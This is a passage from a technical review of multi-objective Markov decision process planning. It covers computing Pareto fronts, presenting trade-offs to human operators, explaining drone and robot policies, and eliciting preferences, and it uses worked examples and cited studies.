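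In 2012, this method was much faster than linear programming and could handle larger models. On a model of a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, it answered a numerical query in 0.87 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for linear programming. On a version with 181,129 states, linear programming ran out of memory, while the new method took under three seconds. Computing a Pareto front for the largest model, a task scheduler with about 2.5 million states, took about 90 minutes.

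The number of rounds can grow exponentially in the worst case, but none of the fronts with two objectives needed more than 11 points. Adding a third objective to a team formation model with 907,993 states increased the front from 6 points to 57 and the computation time from 13 seconds to 142. PRISM still uses value iteration by default for these queries, and its linear programming option supports neither Pareto queries nor time limits.

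The bounds are only as precise as the settings allow. Forejt and colleagues computed fronts to within 0.0001, which is precise enough to compare risks of 1% and 5%, but not crash rates of one in 100,000 and one in a million. Value iteration also stops once the values barely change, which doesn't by itself prove that they are close to the exact answer.

### Coin tosses and a single mission

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the shape of the front for long-run average costs. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and each edge consists of mixtures of the policies at its two ends. The policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state, so an operator who moves between them changes a single decision.

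Forejt and colleagues build a mixture by randomly choosing one deterministic policy at the start and following it throughout. The answer of 14.3 minutes therefore describes a drone that flies P with probability 4/7 and R with probability 3/7.

The 5% risk is an average over that random choice. Four launches in seven follow P, which has a risk of 8%, so if a regulator set a 5% cap to protect people on every flight, most flights would exceed it. PRISM's answer would still be correct, because the query's limit applies to the average risk.

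The coin toss between P and R dominates Q on averages, but it looks much worse when only 16 minutes of daylight remain. In the table's last column, a mission counts as finished only if the drone survives.

| Policy | Average time | Probability of losing the drone | Probability of finishing within 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 minutes | 8% | 92% |
| Q | 15 minutes | 5% | 95% |
| R | 20 minutes | 1% | 0% |
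| Coin toss between P and R | 15 minutes | 4.5% | 46% |

A rescue service that flies a thousand similar missions without a deadline has good reason to replace Q with the coin toss, because on average it would spend the same total time in the air and lose about 45 drones instead of 50.

An operator with one mission to fly before dark, however, should not flip a coin that could select R if they would refuse to launch it at dusk.

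Even without a deadline, the operator has little reason to toss the coin. If they judge a gamble by the average value of its possible outcomes, the toss is worth the average of P and R, so it can't be better than both, but Q can be if the value of a minute depends on how many have already passed.

The designer can fix this by making the deadline an objective. If each step of the model is one minute, `Pmax=? [ F<=16 "finished" ]` computes the highest probability of finishing within 16 minutes. Q has the best value on this objective, so putting all the weight on it selects Q. But this works only if the designer thought of the deadline. Otherwise, the designer can keep Q on the menu by restricting the search to deterministic policies.

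### From a selected point to a policy

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) make this restriction in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* because they care about how a robot behaves in one deployment, not on average over many. In one of their examples, an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while avoiding coral. It should use little energy and follow the preferences that people showed in demonstrations, such as visiting the wreck first. Since the fish can swim anywhere, the researchers model the task as a game in which the fish may make the moves that are worst for the robot.

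Their software works backwards from the end of the task and stores a set of cost pairs for each state. In states where the robot moves, it combines the cost pairs from all the robot's actions and keeps the undominated ones. In states where the fish move, it keeps only the cost pairs the robot can guarantee whichever way they go.

In a small example, the opponent has two possible moves. After one of them, the robot can finish with costs of (5, 5). After the other, it can choose between (1, 10) and (10, 1). Before the opponent moves, the robot can therefore guarantee costs no higher than (5, 10) or no higher than (10, 5), whichever move the opponent makes.

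When a person selects one of these points, another algorithm turns it into a policy by treating the point as a budget. In each state, the algorithm finds an action that leaves enough budget for a guaranteed point of the next state, subtracts the action's cost, and continues. Selecting (5, 10) rules out (10, 1), so the robot must take (1, 10) after the opponent's second move. If the person selected (10, 5), the robot must take (10, 1) instead. The person's selection therefore settles a decision that the robot may not face until much later, if it faces it at all.

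Extracting the policy is fast because the time grows only linearly with the number of states in the game. The worst-case guarantee is stronger than an average-case one, but it is computed as if the fish were trying to defeat the robot, which real fish don't do. As a result, a policy that does well with ordinary fish can be rejected in favor of one that is better only against hostile fish.

Some methods compute a front without producing any policies. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) treats computing the front and finding a policy for a chosen target as separate problems. In a model with finitely many states, each Pareto-optimal point has a policy that attains it exactly. With infinitely many states, policies may only get arbitrarily close to a point, so an operator could select one that no policy attains.

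### Evolving policies

*Evolutionary-Guided Synthesis of Verified Pareto-Optimal MDP Policies* (Gerasimou, Cámara and colleagues, 2022) presents EvoPoli, a tool that searches deterministic policies by imitating evolution. It represents a policy as a list with one entry for each state that offers a choice. It creates new policies by swapping parts of good lists and changing some entries at random. A model checker then computes each candidate's figures, and EvoPoli discards those that break a limit or are dominated.

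This search doesn't use weights, so it can find policies like Q. It also accepts any combination of limits and objectives. At the time, neither PRISM nor Storm, another model checker, could compute a front for several objectives while enforcing limits.

The researchers tested EvoPoli on a medical service that chooses between providers and on a robotic lander that chooses where to dig on another world. The models had between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹³⁸ policies, and each run evaluated 5,000 of them. Average running times ranged from 11 minutes to over seven hours, and EvoPoli was slower than PRISM and Storm.

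On problems that all three tools could handle, EvoPoli's fronts scored better on three standard measures of quality. PRISM and Storm returned mainly policies near the extremes, whereas EvoPoli also found many in between. If mixtures are available, no deterministic policy can beat the exact front, which includes the lines between its corners, so EvoPoli's better scores don't show that the model checkers missed better averages. The extra policies are still valuable to an operator with one mission, because each can be flown as it stands.

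EvoPoli also found different policies with the same figures. If a malfunction makes one unusable, an operator can switch to another without a new search.

The word "verified" in the paper's title refers to each policy's figures, which a model checker computes. The policies are undominated among the candidates that EvoPoli evaluated, but nobody has verified that they are Pareto-optimal among all available policies, and one that EvoPoli did not evaluate may be better. EvoPoli also considers only policies without memory, so it would miss a good plan that depends on where the drone has already been, unless the designer had included that history in the states.

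### Sampling policies

When a model is too large for a model checker to explore, statistical model checking can simulate many runs and estimate the figures from them. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to Pareto fronts.

Their software picks a random number to identify a policy. In each state, it feeds this number and the state into a fixed scrambling function, whose output determines the action. The same number always produces the same decisions, so the software never has to store the policy, even for a model with billions of states.

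Simulating a policy gives an estimate and a margin of error for each objective, which together form a box around the policy's position on the graph. The chance that at least one interval is wrong grows with the number of intervals, so each needs a lower error probability. With 100 policies, two objectives and an overall error probability of 10%, each interval can have at most a 0.05% chance of being wrong. The most pessimistic corners of the boxes, together with mixtures of those corners, then give an inner bound with 90% confidence.

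The software also has to account for luck, because the policy that looks best out of hundreds has probably had some fortunate runs. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore use one set of simulations to select promising policies and a new set to estimate their figures.

The method gives no reliable outer bound in finite time, because nobody knows how likely it is to sample an optimal policy. On one racetrack model, three runs with identical settings but different random seeds gave noticeably different fronts. Simulation can also miss rare accidents. A drone that crashes once in 100,000 flights will almost certainly complete 1,000 simulated flights without a crash, but those flights establish only that the crash rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

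In return, the method can handle larger models. On the largest of one family of test models, Storm ran out of memory after 23 minutes, while each sampling run finished in 11 seconds. A sampled menu is useful when the alternative is no menu, but the operator should see the confidence level and know that a better policy may exist.

### Certificates

Even an exact method depends on complicated software, which may contain bugs. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) therefore presents algorithms that return a certificate along with the answer. A separate, simpler program can check the certificate. The algorithms also return a witness, such as a policy that meets the thresholds.

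The checker can easily confirm a positive answer by recomputing the policy's figures. A negative answer has to cover every possible policy, and a weighted sum helps with this. Suppose someone asks for a drone policy that averages at most 12 minutes with a risk of at most 5%. With weights of 7 and 10, such a policy would score at most 7 × 12 + 10 × 5 = 134. But P, Q and R score 150, 155 and 150, so none of them can meet the request, and no mixture of them can either. The checker needs only the weights and these sums, and doesn't have to repeat the search.

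In a larger model, a certificate of this kind assigns a number to each state, and the checker tests a simple inequality for each available action. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to requirements about behaviour over unlimited time and implements the method. It also shows how to find the smallest part of a model that establishes a result, so an engineer has less to inspect.

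A certificate rules out errors in the calculation but not in the model. If the designer had left the wind out of the model, the certificate for R's 1% risk would still pass every check.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Designers rarely know probabilities exactly. An interval MDP gives each probability as a range, such as 1% to 8%. In *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017) look for policies that meet every threshold for any probabilities within these ranges. They imagine an opponent called nature, which sees each action and then picks the least favorable probabilities allowed.

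One of their examples has two actions, a and b. Action a reaches a target with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and b reaches it with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5. Both ranges have a midpoint of 1/2, so a designer who used single estimates might treat the actions as equal. A cautious designer would choose b because its minimum probability of reaching the target is 2/5, compared with 1/3 for a.

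Hahn and colleagues compute the front with a version of the weighted method in which every step of value iteration assumes nature's worst choice for the policy. The problem is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A policy's worst time and worst risk may come from different choices by nature, so they may never occur together.

Underestimating the wind can reverse the order of Q and R, and a more detailed model shows where the order changes. Suppose R takes the drone over a ridge, where the only danger is a strong gust, and half of such gusts bring the drone down. The designer puts the chance of a gust at 2%, so R has a 1% risk of losing the drone. Q stays in the valley, where trees create a 5% risk.

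| Chance of a strong gust | Risk for Q | Risk for R | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1% | R |
| 8% | 5% | 4% | R |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | Neither |
| 12% | 5% | 6% | Q |

An interval helps if it is realistic. With a range of 1% to 8%, R's risk is at most 4%, so R is safer than Q throughout. Widening the range to 1% to 12% raises R's worst case to 6%, and a method that compares worst cases would then remove R from the menu, although R is safer than Q in most of the range. The upper end of the range determines whether the operator sees R, yet the designer may have had little evidence for choosing it. If the real chance lies outside the range, the guarantee does not apply.

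Comparing ranges can also hide an order that the error doesn't affect. Suppose that gusts threaten Q as well, so that its risk is 4% plus half the chance of a gust. Both drones would face the same wind, and R is 4 percentage points safer at any given chance of a gust. But if that chance is between 1% and 12%, Q's risk runs from 4.5% to 10% and R's from 0.5% to 6%, so the order looks uncertain because the ranges overlap.

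Interval MDPs don't capture this because each uncertain probability can vary separately. Hahn and colleagues note that parametric MDPs can represent such links, since they express probabilities as functions of shared quantities, such as the chance of a gust. With such a model, the designer could tell the operator that R is safer than Q only while the chance of a strong gust on the ridge is below 10%. The operator can compare that threshold with the weather forecast, but can't do the same with a bare figure of 1%.

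## Showing and explaining the options

Software returns the front as a list of numbers, which can be too long to read when there are several objectives. The operator then relies on a chart, a shortlist or an explanation, and whoever designs that aid influences which differences the operator notices.

### Charts, tables and maps

A scatter plot puts one objective on each axis and draws each policy as a point. With two objectives, the operator can see the whole front at once, and the slope between neighbouring points is the trade-off rate. Colour can represent a third objective. For four or more, designers usually draw a separate plot for each pair of objectives, which takes 6 plots for four objectives and 21 for seven. Osika and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that the same policies are then hard to follow from plot to plot.

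A parallel coordinates plot has one vertical axis for each objective and draws each policy as a line that meets every axis at the policy's value. The lines for P and R cross between the time and risk axes because P is faster and R is safer. Crossing lines show a conflict only between neighbouring axes, so the order of the axes determines which conflicts are easy to see. The plot can show many objectives but becomes cluttered with many policies, as it already does in the one Osika and colleagues draw for a reservoir problem with four objectives. Designers can highlight the best policy for each objective, although these extremes may not be the most suitable choices.

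A table gives exact values but makes the shape of the front hard to see. A heat map colours the cells of a table so that high and low values stand out. A radar chart shows each policy as a polygon on axes that spread out from a centre.

An interactive decision map plots two objectives and adds a separate curve for each limit on a third. The curves never cross, so the result resembles a contour map, and sliders set limits on any further objectives. Suppose the drone's menu includes S, the route around the houses, and that Q flies over 380 residents. Moving the limit on residents changes which routes are undominated on time and risk:

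| Most residents a route may fly over | Undominated routes |
|---|---|
| 400 | P (10 minutes, 8%), Q (15 minutes, 5%), R (20 minutes, 1%) |
| 380 | S (12 minutes, 9%), Q, R |
| 350 | S, R |
| 0 | S |

An operator who lowers the limit from 400 to 380 can see that the fastest route now takes two minutes longer and is slightly riskier. These maps can handle three to about eight objectives, but the operator sees the trade-off between only two at a time, and its shape depends on where the sliders for the others are set.

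Plotting each policy as a single point or line also hides uncertainty. R's 1% risk looks equally certain whether or not it depends on a guess about the wind. Osika and colleagues describe a type of heat map that shows how each policy performs in every scenario. It would let the operator see that R loses its advantage in strong gusts.

### Which display helps people choose

The best display depends on the task. *A Multi-task Comparative Study on Scatter Plots and Parallel Coordinates Plots* found that tables were better for looking up values, while parallel coordinates were generally better for finding clusters, outliers and changes. *Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* (Taieb-Maimon, Limonad and colleagues, 2013) found that people understood trade-offs better with parallel coordinates than with a plain table.

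Understanding a chart better doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, asked people to select the best option using scatter plots, parallel coordinates, heat maps or radar charts. People decided faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. The results also suggest that people consider only a limited number of objectives, so an operator who sees a chart of seven may not weigh them all. People who often used charts did better, which suggests that training would help.

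These experiments need a way to tell whether a choice was right. In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018) had people choose holiday packages using parallel coordinates, scatter plots or tables, and checked whether each choice matched the person's reported preferences. They suggest using decision time as a tie-breaker when displays lead to similar accuracy. But *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) also argues that people form their preferences while choosing. If so, someone who says that price matters most and then picks an expensive trip may have learned something from the chart, even though the choice would count as a mistake in a consistency test.

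Cibulski also warns that many visualisation tools address simplified decisions, which may limit their use in real ones. *From Information to Choice* (Oral et al., 2023) reviewed 88 tools and found a notable lack of support for expressing preferences. Most displays of fronts are made for researchers and engineers, but the person choosing may be a city councillor. The evidence gives little reason to use anything more elaborate than a table and a scatter plot for a handful of policies.

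### Making a shortlist

No chart makes hundreds of policies easy to compare, so software often selects a few. Clustering does this by grouping similar policies and picking a representative from each group. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) suggests showing non-technical decision-makers only the most central policy in each cluster. This makes the choice manageable, but it can hide unusual policies. The method requires at least two policies in every cluster, so a policy unlike all the others has to join a group, and the operator may never see it. S could be hidden in this way, even though it is the only route that avoids the houses.

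Software can instead pick policies at even intervals along the front, but which policies it picks depends on the scale. Suppose the risks on a front range from 8% to 0.01%, and the software picks both ends and one policy in between. On an ordinary scale, the middle policy has a risk of about 4%. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold reduction takes up the same distance, it has a risk of about 0.28%. An operator who wants a very safe policy that isn't the slowest one will find the logarithmic scale much more useful.

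### Knee points

A knee is a point on the front where a small gain on one objective starts to cost much more of another. It appeals to designers because it looks like a natural compromise that doesn't require anyone to state a preference. To see whether it really avoids one, suppose a newer drone has four routes:

| Route | Mission time | Probability of losing the drone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 8% |
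| B | 12 minutes | 4% |
| C | 15 minutes | 2% |
| D | 20 minutes | 1% |

Each extra minute reduces risk by 2 percentage points between A and B, about 0.67 between B and C, and 0.2 between C and D. The benefit per minute drops at both B and C, so software needs a rule for choosing between them.

*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) describes a common rule for finding the knee. With two objectives, the software draws a straight line between the best point for each objective and picks the point farthest from the line on the better side. With three, it uses a plane. Here the line runs from A to D, and the farthest point is the one with the lowest value of 7 × minutes + 10 × percentage points. That value is 150 for A and D, 124 for B and 125 for C, so B is the knee.

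This is a weighted sum, and the weights imply that saving a drone is worth about 143 minutes. Nobody chose that figure. It comes from the values of the two end points, and it changes when they do. Suppose the designer adds route E, which takes 30 minutes and has a risk of 0.5%. The line now runs from A to E, a drone is worth about 267 minutes, and the knee moves to C. The operator might never consider flying E, yet its presence changes the recommendation. (An extra option can also influence people's choices directly, which is a separate psychological effect.)

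Changing minutes to seconds does not affect this rule, because it stretches the line and the points together. But switching to a logarithmic scale for risk moves the knee from B to C, even without E.

Another rule picks the point closest to an ideal that combines the best value of each objective, here 10 minutes and 1%. This rule is sensitive even to a change of units:

| Rule | Scales | Route selected |
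|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the line | Minutes and percentage points | B |
| Farthest from the line | Minutes and the logarithm of risk | C |
| Closest to the ideal | Minutes and percentage points | B |
| Closest to the ideal | Seconds and percentage points | A |
| Closest to the ideal | Minutes and drones lost per thousand flights | D |

Designers can avoid the problem with units by dividing each objective by its range on the front. The second rule then picks B, whatever the units. But the range depends on the end points, so adding E still changes the answer to C.

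Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp try to make the end points less extreme by replacing each one with a point where the trade-off rate is still within a set limit. They tested this method on a heating and ventilation problem with three objectives. With the usual end points, the knee rule gave two objectives negative weights, which reward worse results on those objectives, and it selected a dominated solution. With a limit of about 20 to 1 on rescaled axes, it selected a balanced solution. The method kept a region containing only 186 of the 1,520 points they had computed on the front.

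Discarding the other options saves time, but the limit used to discard them is also a value judgement. Few people would use much more energy for a barely noticeable improvement in room temperature. But when a person rather than a drone is at risk, people may accept a long delay to reduce the risk slightly, so the software should not remove that option as impractical.

### Similar figures, different behaviour

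Two routes could both take 15 minutes and have a 5% risk, even though one crosses a forest and the other a school. If nobody has modelled who lives or works below, the routes appear at the same point on every chart. Gerasimou and colleagues' search found different policies with identical values.

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, built a simple test of this problem. A simulated submarine collects treasure and tries to do so quickly, but some of the best policies go left while their neighbours on the front go right. That would matter if the waters on one side were hostile territory and the designer had left this out of the objectives. Their method looks for such differences in four steps:

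1. Run each policy 50 times and record the states and actions.
2. Use a neural network to reduce each recording to three numbers, so that similar runs end up close together, and average the results for each policy.
3. Flag policies that are close on the front but far apart in behaviour.
4. Have a person watch recordings of the flagged policies.

The researchers also measured how well the nearest neighbours on the front matched the nearest neighbours in behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match. The submarine scored about 0.5. A simulated hopping robot with 160 policies scored about 0.95, but two of its neighbouring policies moved very differently. One lunged forward with large movements, while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. A high average score therefore doesn't guarantee that neighbouring policies are interchangeable. The method can also flag differences that hardly matter.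 For a running robot, the researchers could barely see any difference between the policies they selected for inspection.

In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika and colleagues summarise policies with short videos of important moments. They measure the importance of a state s as:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A state is important if Q(s, a) is much higher for the best action than for the worst. The software runs each policy 50 times and uses the policy's five most important states to represent its behaviour. It then clusters the policies by both their figures and their behaviour, and offers several clusterings that balance the two differently.

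Osika and colleagues examined 12 policies for driving on a simulated highway. All of them avoided collisions, so the main trade-off was between speed and staying in the right-hand lane. When the researchers clustered the policies by their figures and separately by their behaviour, the two sets of clusters agreed about as often as chance would predict. For example, three fast policies had similar figures, but in the videos two overtook readily while the third kept a long distance from the car in front, which the researchers considered potentially dangerous on a real road.

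These videos can omit the same harms as the figures, because the importance formula uses only the modelled objectives. If overflight isn't an objective, the moment when a drone passes over a school may not count as important. Mone and colleagues' method can detect such a difference if the recordings include the drone's position, but it can't show whether the difference matters.

Neither paper tested whether its method helps decision-makers. There is some evidence from a related problem, understanding how several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two kinds of summary with 20 participants. They answered questions better with summaries that made cooperation explicit, and took about as long. But they didn't have to choose between policies.

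### Contrasting a policy with its alternatives

An operator who receives a recommendation needs to know what they would gain and lose by rejecting it. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a way to explain this. In their example, a robot has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on people in private areas. The robot's software first finds the best policy for a given set of weights. It then explains that policy as follows:

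1. Take one objective and set a target that improves on the recommended policy by a chosen amount.
2. Find a Pareto-optimal policy that meets the target at the lowest weighted cost on the other objectives.
3. State how much the alternative would improve some objectives and worsen others, and show its route on a map.
4. Repeat for each objective. If the recommended policy already has the best possible value for one, say so.

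For instance, the robot might explain that another route would be 5 minutes faster but would add 0.4 expected collisions, and that it rejected this route because the time saved wasn't worth the extra collisions. The software considers only deterministic policies, partly because a randomised route is harder to describe.

The explanation avoids abstract scores for objectives without a natural unit. For intrusiveness, the robot reports how many places it would pass through without intruding and how many where it would be somewhat or very intrusive, because a score of 7 would mean little to most people.

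The designer has to decide how large an improvement to look for. If the target is too small, the alternative may be almost identical to the recommendation, so Sukkerd and colleagues suggest a larger target, which the software can relax if no policy reaches it.

The size of the target can affect the operator's judgement. Suppose the software recommends R. If it looks for a route at least 4 minutes faster, it finds Q, which saves 5 minutes and adds 4 percentage points of risk. If it looks for one at least 6 minutes faster, it finds P, which saves 10 minutes and adds 7 points. An operator who values a drone at 130 minutes prefers R to Q but prefers P to R. If the explanation shows only Q, this operator will approve R even though they would prefer P.

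### Can people spot the wrong plan?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. All participants were in the United States or Canada, had completed over 50,000 tasks with an approval rate above 97%, and had passed a qualification test. The researchers excluded 7 of the 106 participants for giving invalid answers, leaving 49 in the control group and 50 in the group that received explanations.

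Each participant received a price for each objective, such as $1 for every second of travel time. They then saw three plans for a robot delivering a package and had to decide whether each was the best available at those prices. The plan was the best in half of the 48 questions, and in the rest the robot had used different priorities. One group of participants saw the robot's route on a map, along with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. A second group saw the same information plus one to three alternatives with their gains and losses.

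The paper reports that explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The paper's discussion describes this as being "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but that is a mistake. The statistical model implies these rates of correct answers for a typical participant and question:

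| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's plan was the best | 68% | 89% |
| Another plan was better | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people accepted 68% of the good plans but also 56% of the bad ones, so their approval was weak evidence that a plan suited them. With explanations, they accepted 89% of the good plans and 25% of the bad ones. Correct answers therefore became about 1.3 times as frequent for good plans and 1.7 times as frequent for bad ones, which are still large improvements.

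Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Explanations raised the average from about 2.8 by 0.42 points (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.74). Participants were almost equally confident whether the plan was good or bad, even though those without explanations misjudged bad plans more than half the time.

The researchers combined the two measures into a score from −4 to 4 that rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 points, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.42. The model's estimated average for bad plans rose from about −0.2 to 1.5.

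The results are encouraging for oversight, but the task was easier than a real decision because participants had exact prices and could use a calculator to compare the robot's plan with each alternative. A drone operator has no exact price for a hiker's time in the cold. The study also didn't separate the effect of explaining the alternatives from the effect of showing them. People in the control group had to find a better route on the map themselves, so showing the other routes might have helped as much as explaining them.

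### Explaining the cause

Some explanations concern single actions instead of whole policies. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) asked 100 people to rate seven kinds of explanation for a robot's route. People said they understood an action better when they were given a reason for it, for example that moving east leads to the shortest route. Explaining only the most important decisions saved time but lowered the ratings. These ratings measure how well people thought they understood, which may differ from how well they could spot a mistake. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people's judgements were correct, which is more relevant to an operator who has to approve a plan.

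But gains and losses alone don't show why a better combination is impossible. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave 20 participants four planning problems and asked why adding a restriction made each plan worse or impossible. Participants tended to point to a feature of the problem that caused the difference. For example, someone might explain that a delivery takes longer with another truck because that truck is too heavy for a bridge, rather than say only that it takes a longer route.

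Software can look for such causes by removing a feature, like the bridge's weight limit, and planning again for each truck. If the two plans then take equally long, the limit accounts for the whole difference. If a gap of 10 minutes shrinks to 2, the limit accounts for 80% of the difference.

A drone operator could use this kind of explanation to check the model. A list of gains and losses shows only how much faster and riskier Q is than R. A causal explanation would add that Q's extra risk comes from trees in the valley. If the operator knows that foresters cleared those trees last month, they can tell that the 5% figure is out of date and ask the designer to recompute it.

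## Turning preferences into one policy

An operator who understands the options still has to settle on one. They can pick it themselves, or give software some information about their preferences and let it find a policy that fits.

| Procedure | What the operator must know | What the method assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating weights | What one unit of each objective is worth | The trade-off rate never changes | The weights depend on units the operator may not know |
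| Comparing or ranking policies | Which policy they would rather have | Answers are mostly consistent | The operator tires, or wants something the software can't represent |
| Setting aspiration levels | What result would be good enough | The operator will revise the levels | The operator stops too early |
| Picking a point | How the listed policies compare | The list is short and includes a good policy | The best policy isn't listed |

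### What a weight means

The rescue robot mentioned earlier, from Chen and Parker's work with Boggess and Feng, has to reach a victim by a short route that passes few fire zones. Route B averages 6.66 road blocks and 1.12 fire zones, while Route C averages 8.89 blocks and passes no fire zones. The averages aren't all whole numbers because each attempted move fails one time in ten. A third route is shorter and riskier than both.

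Let w be the weight on distance and 1 − w the weight on fire zones. The weighted sums are:

- B: 6.66w + 1.12(1 − w)
- C: 8.89w

B and C have equal weighted scores when w is about 0.33. The software picks C below that weight and B just above it. Compared with B, C adds 2.23 blocks and avoids 1.12 fire zones, so the operator is deciding whether avoiding a fire zone is worth a detour of about two blocks.

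The weight of 0.33 applies only if the designer measures distance in blocks. Suppose a block is 100 metres long:

| Unit of distance | Route B | Route C | Distance weight where the choice flips | Trade-off rate per fire zone avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.666 | 0.889 | 0.83 | 0.2 kilometres |
| Blocks | 6.66 | 8.89 | 0.33 | 2 blocks |
| Metres | 666 | 889 | 0.005 | 199 metres |

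The trade-off rate is the same distance in every row, but the weight ranges from 0.005 to 0.83. An operator might give both objectives a weight of 0.5 to mean that they matter equally. If the software works in kilometres, a fire zone counts as much as a kilometre, and the operator gets C. If it works in blocks, a fire zone counts as much as one block, and the software ranks B above C. A weight without units is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants. Dividing each objective by its range removes the effect of units but, as with knee points, makes the result depend on the ends of the front.

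Converting weights into a trade-off rate can expose a mistake that few people would notice from the weights themselves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for scoring rules used to train self-driving cars. It finds the mix of successful trips and crashes that a rule scores the same as leaving the car parked, then converts that mix into kilometres driven per crash. In one calculation with 1-kilometre trips, the break-even mix was one successful trip for every three crashes. If each crash happens halfway through a trip, the car drives 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 kilometres per crash, which is obviously too dangerous.

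Even a well-understood weight implies a constant trade-off rate. An operator might accept a two-block detour to avoid a second fire zone but a five-block detour to avoid a third, because the robot can survive only two. A single weight can't represent both rates, and no choice of weights will select a policy like the drone's Q.

### Ranges of weights and multi-strategies

Chen and Parker note that different ways of asking for preferences can produce different weights for the same person, and that preferences change over time. They therefore let each weight be a range. In their example, the weight on distance is between 0.2 and 0.7 and the weight on fire zones is between 0.5 and 0.9. Since the two must add up to one, the distance weight can only be between 0.2 and 0.5, so avoiding a fire zone is worth between one and four blocks.

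B is best at one end of this range and C at the other. Instead of choosing between them, the software produces a multi-strategy, which is a rule that can allow several actions in a state. It does so in four steps:

1. Find the most extreme weight vectors in the range, here (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8).
2. Compute the best policy for each, which gives B and C.
3. Record the lowest and highest value of each objective among these policies. Here they are 6.66 and 8.89 blocks, and 0 and 1.12 fire zones.
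4. Forbid as few actions as possible while keeping every policy that uses only allowed actions within these bounds.

The last step uses mixed-integer linear programming, which is linear programming with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers. Each action has an unknown that is 1 if the software allows it and 0 if not. Each state s also has an unknown H(s) for the longest expected distance that the robot might still travel from there. For every allowed action a, the program requires:

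H(s) ≥ d(s, a) + Σₜ P(t | s, a) × H(t)

Here d(s, a) is the distance the action adds, and P(t | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state t. At the start, H can be at most 8.89. A matching set of unknowns represents the shortest expected distance, and the program does the same for fire zones. For a forbidden action, a large constant makes the inequality always true, so the action doesn't affect the result.

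Suppose the next junction offered a scenic loop that left an expected 10 blocks to travel. Getting to the junction takes 1.11 moves on average, so the expected total from the start could reach 11.11. This exceeds the bound of 8.89, so the software has to forbid either the loop or the move to the junction. Because H covers every combination of allowed actions, the robot can't exceed the bounds by starting on one route and switching to another.

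In this example, exactly two policies, B and C, follow the multi-strategy. If both routes are open and fire then blocks one, the robot can take the other without a new calculation.

The guarantee is limited because the bounds apply to each objective separately. A route with 8.89 blocks and 1.12 fire zones would satisfy both bounds, even though B and C each dominate it. A policy can therefore meet the bounds even if the operator's weights would never select it.

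Vaguer preferences also give the robot more freedom. For a surveillance drone model with 113,901 states, a narrow range of weights left a choice of actions in only one state, while a wide range left a choice in 5,996. The software took 15 seconds for the narrow range and 44 seconds for the wide one. It failed to finish within an hour on a team formation model, even though that model had only 12,475 states. Some of this freedom is useful when roads close. But choosing between B and C also means choosing between distance and fire, so a robot that picks one is deciding a tradeoff the operator left open.

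### Do people prefer the plans built for them?

Chen and Parker tested their method on 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants considered a robot that had to travel a short distance, avoid risk and collect packages. The researchers asked for their preferences in four ways:

- entering a percentage for each objective
- rating the importance of each objective on a scale
- choosing between the names of two objectives, such as distance and risk
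- choosing between two routes, each the best for one objective

The researchers combined each person's four weight vectors into a range and computed plans for three maps. On each map, participants saw a plan based on their preferences next to an arbitrary plan that didn't fit those preferences, without knowing which was which.

Participants chose the preference-based plan in 190 of 300 choices (63%), with rates of 71%, 59% and 60% on the three maps. Participants also rated these plans as more accurate and more satisfying. The overall result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but 59 of 100 choices on one map would not be statistically significant by the same test.

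The other 37% of choices went to the arbitrary plan, which is a lot for a plan that ignored what people had just said. Careless answering could explain part of this. To explain all of it, about 73% of choices would have to be random, assuming everyone else always chose the preference-based plan. That much carelessness seems unlikely, since the researchers rejected responses that failed attention checks.

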